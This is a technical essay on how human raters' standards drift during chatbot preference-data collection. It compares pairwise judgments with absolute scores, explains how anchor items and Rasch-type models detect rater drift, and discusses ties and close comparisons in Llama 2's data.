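Raters who weigh accuracy and style equally prefer answer B, which has the better style, by half a point and pick it about 62% of the time. If they later give accuracy a weight of 0.8, they prefer A, the more accurate answer, by a full point and pick B only 27% of the time. The preference label flips when the weight on accuracy passes 0.6, even though the answers are the same and the raters are no stricter overall.

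This could easily happen in a long project, as raters get used to fluent prose. A reward model trained on data from before and after the change then gets contradictory labels for similar pairs. Nobody seems to have measured how fast raters' weights change during a collection, but research on translation shows that the rating format alone can change what people notice.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors in translations, first one at a time and later two side by side. For Chinese to English, the translators marked more major accuracy errors in the side-by-side format. Some of these were errors they had previously labeled as terminology or style, but many were errors they had not marked at all. A team that switches formats mid-project may therefore change what its raters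 care about, even if the instructions stay the same.

Raters can also become more or less decisive. To allow for this, add a factor k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(k × (r_A − r_B))

Raters nearly always pick the answer they consider better when k is high, and choose almost at random when it is near 0. With a gap of 1, they pick A 62% of the time if k is 0.5, 73% if it is 1, and 82% if it is 1.5. Practice might raise k, and boredom might lower it.

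A change in k changes how large the gap between two models looks, but not which one is favored. Choices alone can't separate k from the gap, because the formula contains only their product. Suppose the new model beat the old one 73% of the time last month, and this month's new model beats the same old one 82% of the time. The model may have improved by half a unit, or the raters may have become more consistent. Strength labels such as "much better" have the same weakness, because raters can change how they use them.

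Comparisons within a round also don't measure progress between rounds. If raters compare version 1's answers only with each other, and version 2's only with each other, each round has its own arbitrary zero point. The data then fits a large improvement, no improvement and a decline equally well.

Some pairs have to cross the gap between rounds, with version 1's answer next to version 2's answer to the same prompt. The Llama 2 team's habit of sampling from both the old and the new model makes such pairs possible. If version 2 wins 73% of them, it is ahead by 1. The standard error of that gap is

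1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of comparisons and p is the share that version 2 wins. With 1,000 comparisons at 73%, it is about 0.07, if each comparison is independent of the others. If a team links five versions in a chain, each compared only with the one before, the errors of the four links combine to about 0.14. The chain also assumes that raters kept the same weights throughout. If they favored style in the second round and accuracy in the fourth, the total is a sum of gaps that measure different things.

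Raw win rates are especially misleading when models face different opponents. A model that wins half its comparisons against strong opponents may be better than one that wins 70% against weak ones. The Bradley-Terry formula can correct for this, but only if enough comparisons link the opponents to each other.

### When the same people do both

A choice between two answers can hold less information than a 7-point score because it has two possible outcomes instead of seven, but it is still informative when the answers are close in quality. If raters' noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, one choice between two equally good answers gives 75% as much statistical information about the gap as an exact reading of how much better one answer seemed to the rater. At a gap of 2 on the formula's log-odds scale, the figure drops to about 31% because the result is easier to predict. A team that wants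 to learn the most from each comparison should therefore avoid pairs with an obvious winner.

Coarse scales also lose information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2024) had annotators score two chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then pick the better one and rate the difference from "slightly better" to "much better". When the two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. That correlation is probably inflated, because annotators chose just after scoring, and most people would want the two to match.

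It is less clear whether people agree with each other more when they compare answers than when they score them. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, CoMeDi workshop, 2025) tested this on 720 pairs of chatbot answers from Anthropic's public data. In the study, 33 graduate students took part, and two of them judged each pair, both by rating each answer separately from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two answers.

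Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for side-by-side comparisons that also recorded how strong each preference was. When they reduced both to which answer was better, kappa was 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for comparisons. They found no evidence that preference data is of higher quality than scores.

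Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the preference implied by a student's two scores matched the same student's direct choice in only 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as a third option. They suggest that the two formats measure different things. They may be right, but they did not have students repeat the same format, so the mismatch could also come from ordinary inconsistency. In the study of chatbots with memory, people who repeated a comparison after three days chose the same answer only 68% of the time. The students' instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, which gave them room to change their minds.

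In the study by Song and colleagues, translators agreed slightly more when they compared two translations than when they judged one at a time. The same three people rated each translation in every format. When they marked errors one translation at a time, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.22 from Chinese to English and 0.23 from English to German. It rose to 0.24 for both when they chose the better of two translations, and to 0.25 and 0.36 when they marked errors side by side. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. That doesn't show that a comparison is cheaper than a quick score from 1 to 7, because marking every error is slow.

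The case for comparisons is stronger when the goal is to find out which of two systems is better. Camp and colleagues took 40 pairs of speech systems that Google had tested both ways and repeated all the tests. The correlation between the first and second runs was 0.975 for direct comparisons and 0.835 for differences in mean score. Most of these pairs were close in quality. When Camp and colleagues paired systems at random, which made the gaps larger, the correlation for score differences was 0.945. Comparisons therefore help most when a new version is only a little better than the last one, as is usual late in training.

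The same tests showed that the usual error bars are too small, because the standard formula treats every rating as independent when one listener's ratings tend to be high or low together. Repeated MOS results varied 2.8 times as much as the formula predicted, and repeated comparisons 1.7 times as much. A team that treats 1,000 scores from 20 raters as independent can therefore mistake chance differences for progress. Camp and colleagues recommend calculating the error by resampling whole listeners instead of single ratings. They also found that comparisons depended less on the number of listeners, so they may suit a small pool of raters better.

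Scores and side-by-side preferences work about equally well as training data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on scores and on preferences for the same answers, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one good and one worse answer. A model trained to predict helpfulness scores got 93.0% right. One trained on preferences with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss got 91.5%, or 92.7% when strong preferences counted for more. The best result, 94.1%, came from training on the scores first and then on the preferences, with some further adjustment. All of the data came from one project, so the test didn't cover scores pooled from rounds with different standards.

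### When an answer has to be good enough

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a child. One answer recommends twice the safe dose, and the other recommends three times the safe dose. Every rater will correctly prefer the smaller overdose, so the comparison label will reward an answer that no one should ever see.

For questions like this, a team needs an absolute judgment. On their comparison form, Wang and colleagues let annotators mark that neither answer was valid if both were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. They left those judgments out of the preference data, but a team could keep them to count how often the model fails completely. That count includes only prompts where both answers fail, so it misses an unsafe answer paired with a good one. For safety, a team should ask about each answer separately.

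Absolute judgments, unlike comparisons, are affected when raters' standards shift. If raters' idea of "unsafe" widens to include borderline answers, the measured failure rate could stay level while the model gets safer.

Specific wording probably makes a threshold more stable. A rater has less room to become stricter when asked "Does the answer recommend more than the maximum dose on the label?" than when asked "Is this answer unsafe?" But wording alone is unlikely to prevent the shift, since people's judgments of made-up shapes changed even when they were given a definition and examples.

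### Several answers on one screen

Some researchers try to get absolute scores and direct comparisons from the same judgment. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) does this for translation. In error span annotation (ESA), a translator marks the mistakes in a text and then gives it an overall score. In the contrastive version, the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side, marks minor and major errors in each, and scores each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5.

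Each band of the scale has a description. A score of 85 or more means the meaning is complete and the text needs little or no proofreading. A score between 45 and 60 means the translation is usable only after substantial revision. Because these descriptions are based on how much editing the text needs, they should be harder to reinterpret than "good" or "fair".

Zouhar and colleagues tested the new instructions and scale separately in a small trial, with only one translation on the screen. Average disagreement between two annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but annotating each segment (roughly a paragraph) took about 11% longer. The annotators also preferred the new scale to the old one.

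In the main experiment, professional translators judged translations from nine English-to-Japanese systems and one human translator. The number of translations on the screen varied from one to four. The last column of this table averages the scores that Zouhar and colleagues report for all ten.

| Translations on the screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between two annotators (points) | Disagreement with the same annotator's repeat (points) | Mean score of the ten systems |
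|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once, which cut the time per segment by 31%. This is probably because annotators read the source text once instead of three times. The gain in quality was smaller. Annotators agreed with each other more when they saw three translations, but they were no better at repeating their own scores than when they saw one. Asked how many translations they could handle at once, they said two to four.

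The same ten systems scored almost 7 points higher on average when annotators saw two at a time than when they saw one. The ranking barely changed, but a team that switched from one answer per screen to two between rounds would record higher scores even if the model had not improved.

Zouhar and colleagues also tested for a contrast effect, where a translation scores lower because a better one is on the same screen. They found a drop of about half a point out of 100 on average, which is less than most of the differences between systems. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' side-by-side error marking, GPT-4's German translations got almost the same score next to a competing system's translations as next to human ones.

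This doesn't necessarily contradict the speech studies, where older voices scored a full point lower on a 5-point scale when rated alongside better ones, because the two kinds of study changed different things. Cooper and Yamagishi changed everything a listener heard in the test. Zouhar and colleagues changed only which translations appeared on screen together, and over the whole experiment every annotator rated the same mixture of strong and weak systems. Their result is good evidence that the other translations on the screen do little to distort scores when the overall mixture stays the same. It is little help in predicting what happens when every translation improves, as chatbot answers do between rounds. A team that adopts this format for training should therefore still treat its scores as relative to the round.

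The method needs some adapting for a chatbot. Translators share a source text and a fairly clear idea of what counts as an error, whereas two good wedding toasts may have almost nothing in common. Three long answers to a programming question might also be too much to read at once.

### Matching the format to the purpose

A team should ask raters for side-by-side comparisons when it wants to rank models or answers, or to train a reward model on which of two answers is better. It should keep the form and instructions the same from round to round and choose pairs whose winner isn't obvious. If answers are so close that raters often want to call a tie, the team needs a rule for ties before it collects more data.

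Comparing each new version with an old one is a safer way to track progress over months than plotting mean scores. The same raters should judge both versions' answers to the same prompts in the same session. This stops working when the new version wins nearly every time. A win rate of 97% corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 in log-odds and one of 99% to about 4.6, so a few odd judgments can move the estimate by a whole unit. The team should then switch to a more recent opponent, after comparing the two opponents with each other. If managers insist on a score out of 7, raters can score the old and new versions in the same shuffled batch, and the team can report the difference.

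Checking whether answers meet a threshold, such as being safe enough to release, requires absolute judgments. Each question should cover one answer and be as specific as possible. The team also has to check whether raters still apply the threshold as they did at the start, by having them judge a fixed set of answers.

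## Measuring drift with answers that never change

A team can measure how far its raters' standards have moved by including the same answers, called anchor items, in every round. It can then add the difference back to the model's scores.

Exam boards have a similar problem when they want this year's essay marks to mean the same as last year's. Researchers have studied shifting standards in exam marking since at least 1980, and most of the evidence on anchor items comes from that work, with some from speech and translation. Applying this evidence to people who rate a language model over months of training is an inference.

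### Choosing the anchors

A good set of anchors covers the whole range of quality, because raters may become stricter about middling answers than about terrible ones. It should include some answers better than most of what the model produces in round 1, since the model will catch up. Those can come from a stronger model or a skilled writer. Questions about things that change, such as which phone to buy, make poor anchors, because old answers to them really do get worse.

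A team may well find drift that isn't there if it chooses which answers to re-rate by their round 1 scores. For example, to cover the range, it might pick 20 answers that scored 1, 20 that scored 2, and so on up to 7, then re-rate these 140 answers in round 2 and compare the two averages.

This happens because an answer's first score is partly luck. Some of the answers that scored 7 got a generous rater, and they will tend to score lower next time. Suppose the answers in round 1 averaged 3.0 and half of the variation in their scores was luck. An answer's second score will then fall, on average, halfway between its first score and 3.0, so answers that scored 7 will average 5 and answers that scored 1 will average 2. The average of all 140 anchors will fall from 4.0 to 3.5, even though no rater's standards have changed. If the answers in round 1 had averaged 5.0, the same selection would have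 made the raters look half a point more lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, tested this with simulated exam papers, so they knew whether the scoring had drifted. They re-scored between 50 and 1,000 papers at a time. One method they tried was a paired t-test, which checks whether the average change in score differs from zero. When they used it on equal numbers of papers at each score, it reported drift far too often in scoring that hadn't drifted. Re-scoring more papers doesn't help, because it reduces the random error but not the bias.

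The paired t-test worked properly when the re-scored papers had the same mix of scores as the original exam. But a team that samples this way gets very few anchors at the rare scores. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what schoolchildren know, combines the two designs, partly to have enough papers at rare scores to diagnose problems.

Donoghue and Sgammato's solution works with any mix of anchors, but it needs some papers to have received a second score during the original marking. For papers whose first score was k, they compare the average second score from the original marking, x̄ₖ, with the average score from the later marking, ȳₖ. Luck in the first score affects both averages equally, so it cancels. They then combine the results for all the scores:

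E = Σ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

wₖ is how common score k was in the original marking, and sₖ is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. An E above 1.96 means that raters have probably become stricter, and an E below −1.96 means that they have probably become more lenient. In the simulations, this test raised a false alarm about 2% of the time, regardless of how the papers were picked. It detected real changes in scoring 79% of the time on average, though that average includes both large and tiny changes.

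A team that is just starting can get the same protection more simply by picking anchors using one set of ratings, discarding those ratings, and having raters score the anchors again before round 1 ends. The new scores are the baseline for every later round.

### Hiding the anchors among new answers

Raters shouldn't know which answers are anchors, because people may take more care over an answer if they think it's a test. Anchors should look the same as new answers and cover similar prompts. The share of anchors should also stay the same from round to round, because old, weak answers widen the range of quality in a batch, which may itself make raters more generous to the other answers.

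Raters should see anchors throughout a session. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished two ways essay scoring becomes inconsistent. Raters can gradually move away from the agreed criteria during a session, or they can apply the criteria differently in different sessions. A team that puts all its anchors at the start of the day will catch only the second problem. If it places them at random positions, it can also catch the first by comparing anchor ratings from early and late in the day.

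Some features of annotation software can make drift harder to measure. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a tool for rating translations with an optional setting that sends raters more output from the best-performing models. This saves money if the aim is to find the best model, but it would gradually remove the weak anchors. Zouhar and colleagues let their translators change earlier scores, which probably makes the scores within a session more consistent. A team that allows this should also save the original scores, because a rater who revises her morning scores in the afternoon otherwise erases the evidence that her standard moved.

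### Estimating the shift

In the invented example of three rounds, the mean ratings were 4.0, 4.3 and 4.4, and three different histories fitted them equally well. Suppose the team had included anchors with a baseline of 4.0 in every round. Then

shift = anchors' baseline rating − anchors' rating now

corrected mean = mean rating of the new answers + shift

If the anchors score 4.0, 3.5 and then 3.0, ratings have shifted down from round 1 by 0.5 in round 2 and 1.0 in round 3. Adding the shifts back gives corrected means of 4.3 + 0.5 = 4.8 and 4.4 + 1.0 = 5.4. The model kept improving, and the raw means levelled off only because raters became stricter. The other two histories would have produced different anchor ratings.

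| What happened | Observed means | Anchor ratings | Corrected means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps improving, raters get stricter | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 | 4.0, 4.8, 5.4 |
| Model slows down, raters stay the same | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 |
| Model does not improve, raters get more lenient | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 |

This correction adds the same amount to every score. If the shift depends on quality, the team needs anchors at several quality levels so it can interpolate between them. Suppose that in round 3 anchors with a baseline of 4 score 3.0 and anchors with a baseline of 6 score 5.3. A new answer that scores 4.4 is 1.4 points above the lower group, and the two groups are 2.3 points apart. Its score on the baseline scale is therefore 4 + 2 × (1.4 / 2.3), or about 5.2. Adding a flat 1.0 would have given 5.4.

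A team that collects comparisons can use fixed pairs of answers as anchors. A uniform rise in standards won't show up in them, but a change in what raters care about will. In the earlier example of an accurate answer and a well-written one, raters chose the well-written answer 62% of the time at first, and 27% of the time once they began to care more about accuracy. With 50 judgments of such pairs in each round, that difference is nearly four times its standard error. Detecting a drop from 62% to 55% with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result) would take about 770 judgments a round.

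Fixed pairs, unlike new answers alone, can also show whether raters have become more decisive. If the better answer starts to win more often in all kinds of fixed pairs, the raters are probably choosing more consistently.

### How many ratings it takes

Suppose a single rating varies around its item's mean with a standard deviation of 1.2. The team rates each of n anchors once in each of two rounds and averages the changes. The standard error of the shift is then

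SE = 1.2 × √2 / √n

The √2 is there because both ratings are noisy. With 100 anchors, the standard error is 0.17, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.33 on each side. In the running example, the model's corrected gain between rounds 2 and 3 was 0.6. With 100 anchors, its interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.9, which excludes the observed gain of 0.1.

Smaller shifts need many more ratings. To detect a shift of size δ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

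n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1.2² / δ²

Detecting a shift of 0.25 takes about 360 anchor ratings per round, and detecting a shift of 0.5 takes about 90. In a round of 5,000 ratings, 360 anchor ratings would be about 7% of the work. Three raters could each score the same 120 answers to reach 360, but using more answers is better if ratings shift more on some anchors than on others.

Zouhar and colleagues' repeated translations provide a rough check on the standard deviation of 1.2. Two annotators who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 to 1.1 on a 7-point scale. When the same annotator scored a translation twice, the standard deviation was about 0.45 to 0.75. If a team returns each anchor to the same rater and the standard deviation is 0.6, detecting a shift of 0.25 takes about 90 ratings instead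 of 360. But a rater who remembers her old score may repeat it.

All of these figures assume that every rater shifts by the same amount. In practice, one rater may become a full point stricter while another doesn't change. If the raters' individual shifts have a standard deviation of s, and R raters score the anchors in both rounds, the standard error becomes

SE = √(2 × 1.2² / n + s² / R)

More anchors shrink only the first term. The table shows what happens if s is 0.4.

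| Raters | Anchors per rater | Anchor ratings per round | Standard error | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, all shifting equally | | 360 | 0.09 | 80% |
| 12 | 30 | 360 | 0.15 | 40% |
| 12 | 300 | 3,600 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 36 | 10 | 360 | 0.11 | 61% |
| 56 | 10 | 560 | 0.09 | 80% |

With 12 raters, using ten times as many anchors raises the chance of detecting drift only from 40% to 56%. Tripling the number of raters raises it slightly more, without requiring extra ratings.

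The extra uncertainty matters when the team wants to draw conclusions about raters in general, or when some raters score the anchors and others score the new answers. If the same 12 people do all the rating and the team only wants to correct its own averages, it needs only their average shift, and the standard error goes back to 0.09. But each rater's share of the anchors then has to match her share of the new answers. If the strictest rater scored a third of the anchors and a twentieth of the new answers, the team would correct too much.

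### Finding out which raters have moved

A team that looks only at the average change in its raters' severity could miss drift, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods of scoring essays for California's Golden State Examination. The raters drifted toward the mean, so harsh raters became milder and mild ones harsher.

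A single rater's shift is hard to measure, though. With ten anchors per round, its standard error is 0.54, which is larger than most shifts a team would worry about. Testing 36 raters in each of 10 rounds at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms if nobody's standard had moved.

Exam researchers usually handle this with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates the severity of each rater separately from the quality of the work. In the version that allows for drift,

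log-odds of a score of k rather than k − 1 = 1.7 × (quality − severity − step)

Each rater has a separate severity for each period, and the step is how hard it is to get from a score of k − 1 to k. Suppose a rater is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5. If her severity then rises by 0.3, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 fall by 0.51, and when she gives one of these two scores, it is a 5 only about 38% of the time.

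Older many-facet Rasch models estimate a rater's severity separately for each period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, assumes instead that a rater's severity in one period is close to her severity in the previous one. The model also estimates how much each rater's severity tends to move between periods. Uto bases this design on earlier studies, which found that some raters stay stable and others change gradually.

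The effect of this assumption is to discount surprising results from small samples. Suppose a rater was 0.2 points stricter than at baseline last month, and her ten anchors this month suggest 1.2. If her standard usually moves by about 0.2 a month, the best estimate is only about 0.3, because the jump is probably noise. If it usually moves by 0.5, the estimate is about 0.7. (This treats last month's figure as exact, which makes the arithmetic simpler.)

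A chatbot team would have to adapt the method, because Uto's statistical model assumes that examinees' abilities follow the same distribution in every period. That is reasonable if a rater marks exam papers in random order, but a chatbot's answers get better with every round of training. Without anchors to link the rounds, some of that improvement would probably appear in the estimates as greater rater leniency.

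Some testing programs link one year to the next through raters instead of papers, relying on scores from people whose severity has stayed the same. This is risky if individual raters are unpredictable. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their severity and consistency weren't stable. Both were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one exam session to the next. A team therefore shouldn't measure each rater once at the start and apply that correction for the rest of the project.

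### Retraining raters or correcting scores

When anchor scores show a shift, a team can try to return the raters to their original standard or adjust the scores. Retraining makes sense if only a few raters have shifted. It usually involves showing raters some answers with their intended scores and discussing where their own scores differ. These answers should not be the hidden anchors, because a rater who has just been told that an answer is a 4 will give it a 4 next time, even if her standard has shifted.

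There is less evidence that retraining works than one might expect. While tracking severity, Hoskens and Wilson gave feedback to table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to their raters. But the planned comparison with a control group failed, which Hoskens and Wilson attributed to contamination (in such a study, this usually means that feedback reached the control group). They therefore couldn't show that feedback had caused the drift toward the mean. Severity has also drifted in programs that gave raters regular calibration sessions and frequent feedback.

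If all the raters have drifted by about the same amount, correcting the scores is cheaper and less disruptive. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes two ways to do this after an exam. Statisticians can adjust scores by the measured drift, as in the running example, or fit a model of the raters and estimate the most accurate score for each response. A team training a chatbot can also keep the raw scores and let the reward model estimate the shift.

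*The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* shows the first approach on a real statewide exam in reading and writing. Raters re-scored the first year's test, and the researchers used the new scores to put the second year's scores on the first year's scale. The samples included about 1,200 students from the first year and 2,000 from the second.

Sometimes neither remedy is good enough. Donoghue and Sgammato note that an exam program may have to treat a question as a different question each year, or drop it. For a chatbot team, the equivalent is to report scores within each round and make no claim about progress between rounds.

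A team should decide in advance how large a shift would make it act, because a large enough set of anchors will detect shifts too small to matter. Measurement Inc. reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that its raters' mathematics scoring stayed stable. The raters became slightly harsher on short English answers and on some essay traits, and moderately more lenient on other essay traits. The combined effect on students was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

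That is reassuring about exams, though it comes from a company describing its own work. A chatbot team should expect more drift. Its model improves every week, whereas the quality of students' essays probably changes little from year to year. Its raters also judge writing such as wedding toasts, which is harder to check than mathematics answers.

### Old voices in new listening tests

The organizers of the Blizzard Challenge, a contest for synthetic voices, once tried using old systems as anchors. *The Blizzard Challenge 2009* (King and Karaiskos, 2009) describes how they entered three systems from earlier contests alongside 19 new ones, hoping to make different years comparable. For two of the old systems, and for recordings of the real speaker, the paper also reports results from previous contests. The results include naturalness, which is the mean rating on a scale from 1 to 5, and error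 rate, which is the share of words that listeners got wrong when they typed out nonsense sentences.

| | Naturalness 2007 | Naturalness 2008 | Naturalness 2009 | Word errors 2008 | Word errors 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 22% | 14% |
| Festival system | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 35% | 25% |
| HTS 2005 system | | 2.9 | 2.7 | 33% | 23% |

The benchmarks worked as anchors for word errors. All three of their error rates fell by about a third between 2008 and 2009, which showed that the test had become easier. The organizers had used simpler sentences in 2009. Without the benchmarks, a new system with a 25% error rate that year might have looked like a big improvement over the previous year's systems.

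Naturalness scores moved less consistently. Between 2008 and 2009, real speech gained 0.1 points, while Festival lost 0.4 and HTS 2005 lost 0.2. Listeners would seem to have become much stricter if Festival were the only anchor, but slightly more lenient if real speech were. These anchors were imperfect because the sentences and listeners changed each year. Still, the 2009 averages rest on roughly 460 ratings each, so chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop of 0.4.

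The three benchmarks ranked in the same order every year. King and Karaiskos conclude that it may be possible to compare a system's rank relative to the benchmarks across years, but they advise against comparing the scores themselves. They also kept the results of a team that asked to withdraw after the test, because listeners had judged every other system partly against that team's voice.

Other listening tests include anchors in every session. In MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), listeners rate several versions of a recording, including an unlabeled copy of the original and at least one deliberately poor version. The original should score near the top and the poor version near the bottom, which should fix both ends of the scale. But Cooper and Yamagishi cite a study in which researchers kept these anchors constant and varied the other samples. Scores still changed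 depending on whether the test contained more good samples or more bad ones.

Parducci's range-frequency formula predicts this. In the earlier example, adding good answers to a batch ranging from quality 2 to 6 lowered the score of the quality 5 answer by a point and a half. Anchors of quality 2 and 6 would have scored 1 and 7 both times, because the formula always gives the worst and best items the bottom and top scores. A team relying on them would have measured no drift. Most anchors should therefore be similar in quality to most of the new answers, with only a few at the extremes.

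Translation researchers have also seen ratings depend on the competing outputs. Zouhar and colleagues found only a tiny effect, but they list several earlier studies that observed it, including a 2014 paper by Graham and colleagues on whether machine translation was improving over time. They also cite Knowles and Lo, who argued in 2025 that annotators' scores are better calibrated when annotators see more of the surrounding context. This suggests that a team should show an anchor with its whole conversation every time, because hiding the earlier turns in a later version of the interface would make it a different item.

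### How anchors go wrong

Raters may recognize an anchor, particularly if it's funny or strange. If they remember their old score and repeat it, the anchors will show no drift while the scores of new answers keep falling. Giving each anchor to a different rater every round avoids this. With 360 anchors and 36 raters, each rater could score ten a round for 36 rounds without seeing a repeat. The drift estimates will be noisier, though, because the team is no longer comparing each rater's scores with their own earlier ones.

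How long raters remember their earlier ratings is unclear. In the study of chatbots with memory, people reversed about a third of their choices after three days, so they were probably not recalling all of their earlier picks. Zouhar and colleagues repeated translations within a single campaign. Both gaps are too short to show how much someone's ratings of the same chatbot answer would change over several months, which people running a long project need to know.

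Old answers can also look dated. Each generation of chatbots has its habits, such as too many emojis or a stock apology in the opening line, and raters may come to dislike these more than other flaws. The anchors then lose more points than a new answer of the same quality would, and the team corrects too much. In the running example, suppose 0.4 of the anchors' 1.0-point drop came from their old-fashioned style. The right correction for round 3 would then be 0.6, and the model's true mean would be 5.0 rather than 5.4. Including a few anchors by skilled human writers can help catch this, because their style may age more slowly. If scores fall for the old chatbot answers but not for the human ones, the correction may be too large.

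The model may also improve until nearly all its new answers are better than the best anchor. The team can then measure how raters score mediocre work but has to guess how they score good work. It should therefore add some current answers to the anchor set in every round. Suppose an answer added in round 3 scores 5.0, when the shift is 1.0. Its quality on the round-1 scale is 6.0, so if it scores 4.8 in round 4, the shift has grown to 1.2.

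Each replacement adds error, because the uncertainty of the old anchors carries over to the new ones. If each replacement has a standard error of 0.17, four in a row have a combined standard error of 0.34. Keeping some of the original anchors in every round limits this buildup, even if most of them have become too easy to be useful.

Eventually, corrected scores exceed the top of the scale. On a scale that ends at 7, a new answer that scores 6.5 in round 3 would have a corrected quality of 7.5. Raters in round 1 would have given it a 7, but they would also have given a 7 to a considerably worse answer. The corrected number still shows that the answer is very good by the original standard, but it no longer predicts the score those raters would have given.

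## When the compared answers become hard to tell apart

Side-by-side comparisons are less affected by some kinds of drift in raters' standards, but only if raters can tell which answer is better. Early in training, a rater might compare two wedding toasts, one of which gets the groom's name wrong. Later, both toasts are warm, accurate and about the right length, and a rater who has to pick one is close to guessing.

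In 2023, Meta published a detailed record of compared answers becoming hard to tell apart during the training of a language model. More recent evidence on how to respond comes from machine translation, where the best systems have also become hard to tell apart. The methods for analyzing ties come from statistics.

### Meta's fourteen weekly batches

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, had to choose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". *Llama 2* reports that the share of the weakest label rose dramatically over the batches, while the share of strong preferences fell.

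Meta's explanation is that the model improved until annotators were choosing between two equally good answers. That is plausible, but any of three other changes over the same weeks could also have made it harder to choose. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later, and it kept adding annotators. The average example, including the earlier conversation, also grew from 547 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,008.

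The reward models had trouble with the same pairs as the annotators. This table shows how often the reward models picked the answer the annotator had picked.

| Annotator's label | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
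| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The models did little better than a coin flip on the weakest label. The table also gives a rough idea of how common weak preferences were. If the overall safety figure of 64.5% is a plain average over pairs, the two weakest labels must have made up at least 56% of the pairs.

Meta also had three annotators compare its finished models with other companies' models. It measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the models were closely matched. The largest Llama 2 model was closely matched with ChatGPT, winning 36% of those comparisons, tying 31.5% and losing 32.5%.

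Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that raters have become careless. If each rating is an answer's quality plus random noise, the correlation between two raters' scores is

correlation = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Suppose quality and rater noise both have a standard deviation of 1.2, so the correlation between two raters' scores is 0.5. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation of their quality falls to 0.6, the correlation drops to 0.2, even though the raters are as careful as before.

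Agreement between annotators also varied widely in the 2025 round of an annual machine translation contest, which evaluated 60 systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For most source texts, annotators scored at least one system's translation between 90 and 100 out of 100. The correlation between annotators was 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese, but 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

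### What a close comparison costs

When two models are close, a team needs far more comparisons to find out which is better. Suppose raters prefer the better model's answer with probability p. To distinguish p from a coin flip with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| Share preferring the better model | Gap in reward | Comparisons needed |
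|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 35 |
| 65% | 0.6 | 85 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 190 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 780 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. These counts apply only if every comparison is independent, so a team with a few raters who each judge many pairs needs more.

A team that discards ties has to collect more comparisons. Excluding ties, the largest Llama 2 model won 52.6% of its comparisons with ChatGPT. Detecting a lead that small takes about 3,000 comparisons with a winner, or about 4,400 in total if 31.5% are ties. Meta used about 4,200 prompts for this matchup, which is slightly too few if the three annotators' judgments of each prompt count as one comparison.

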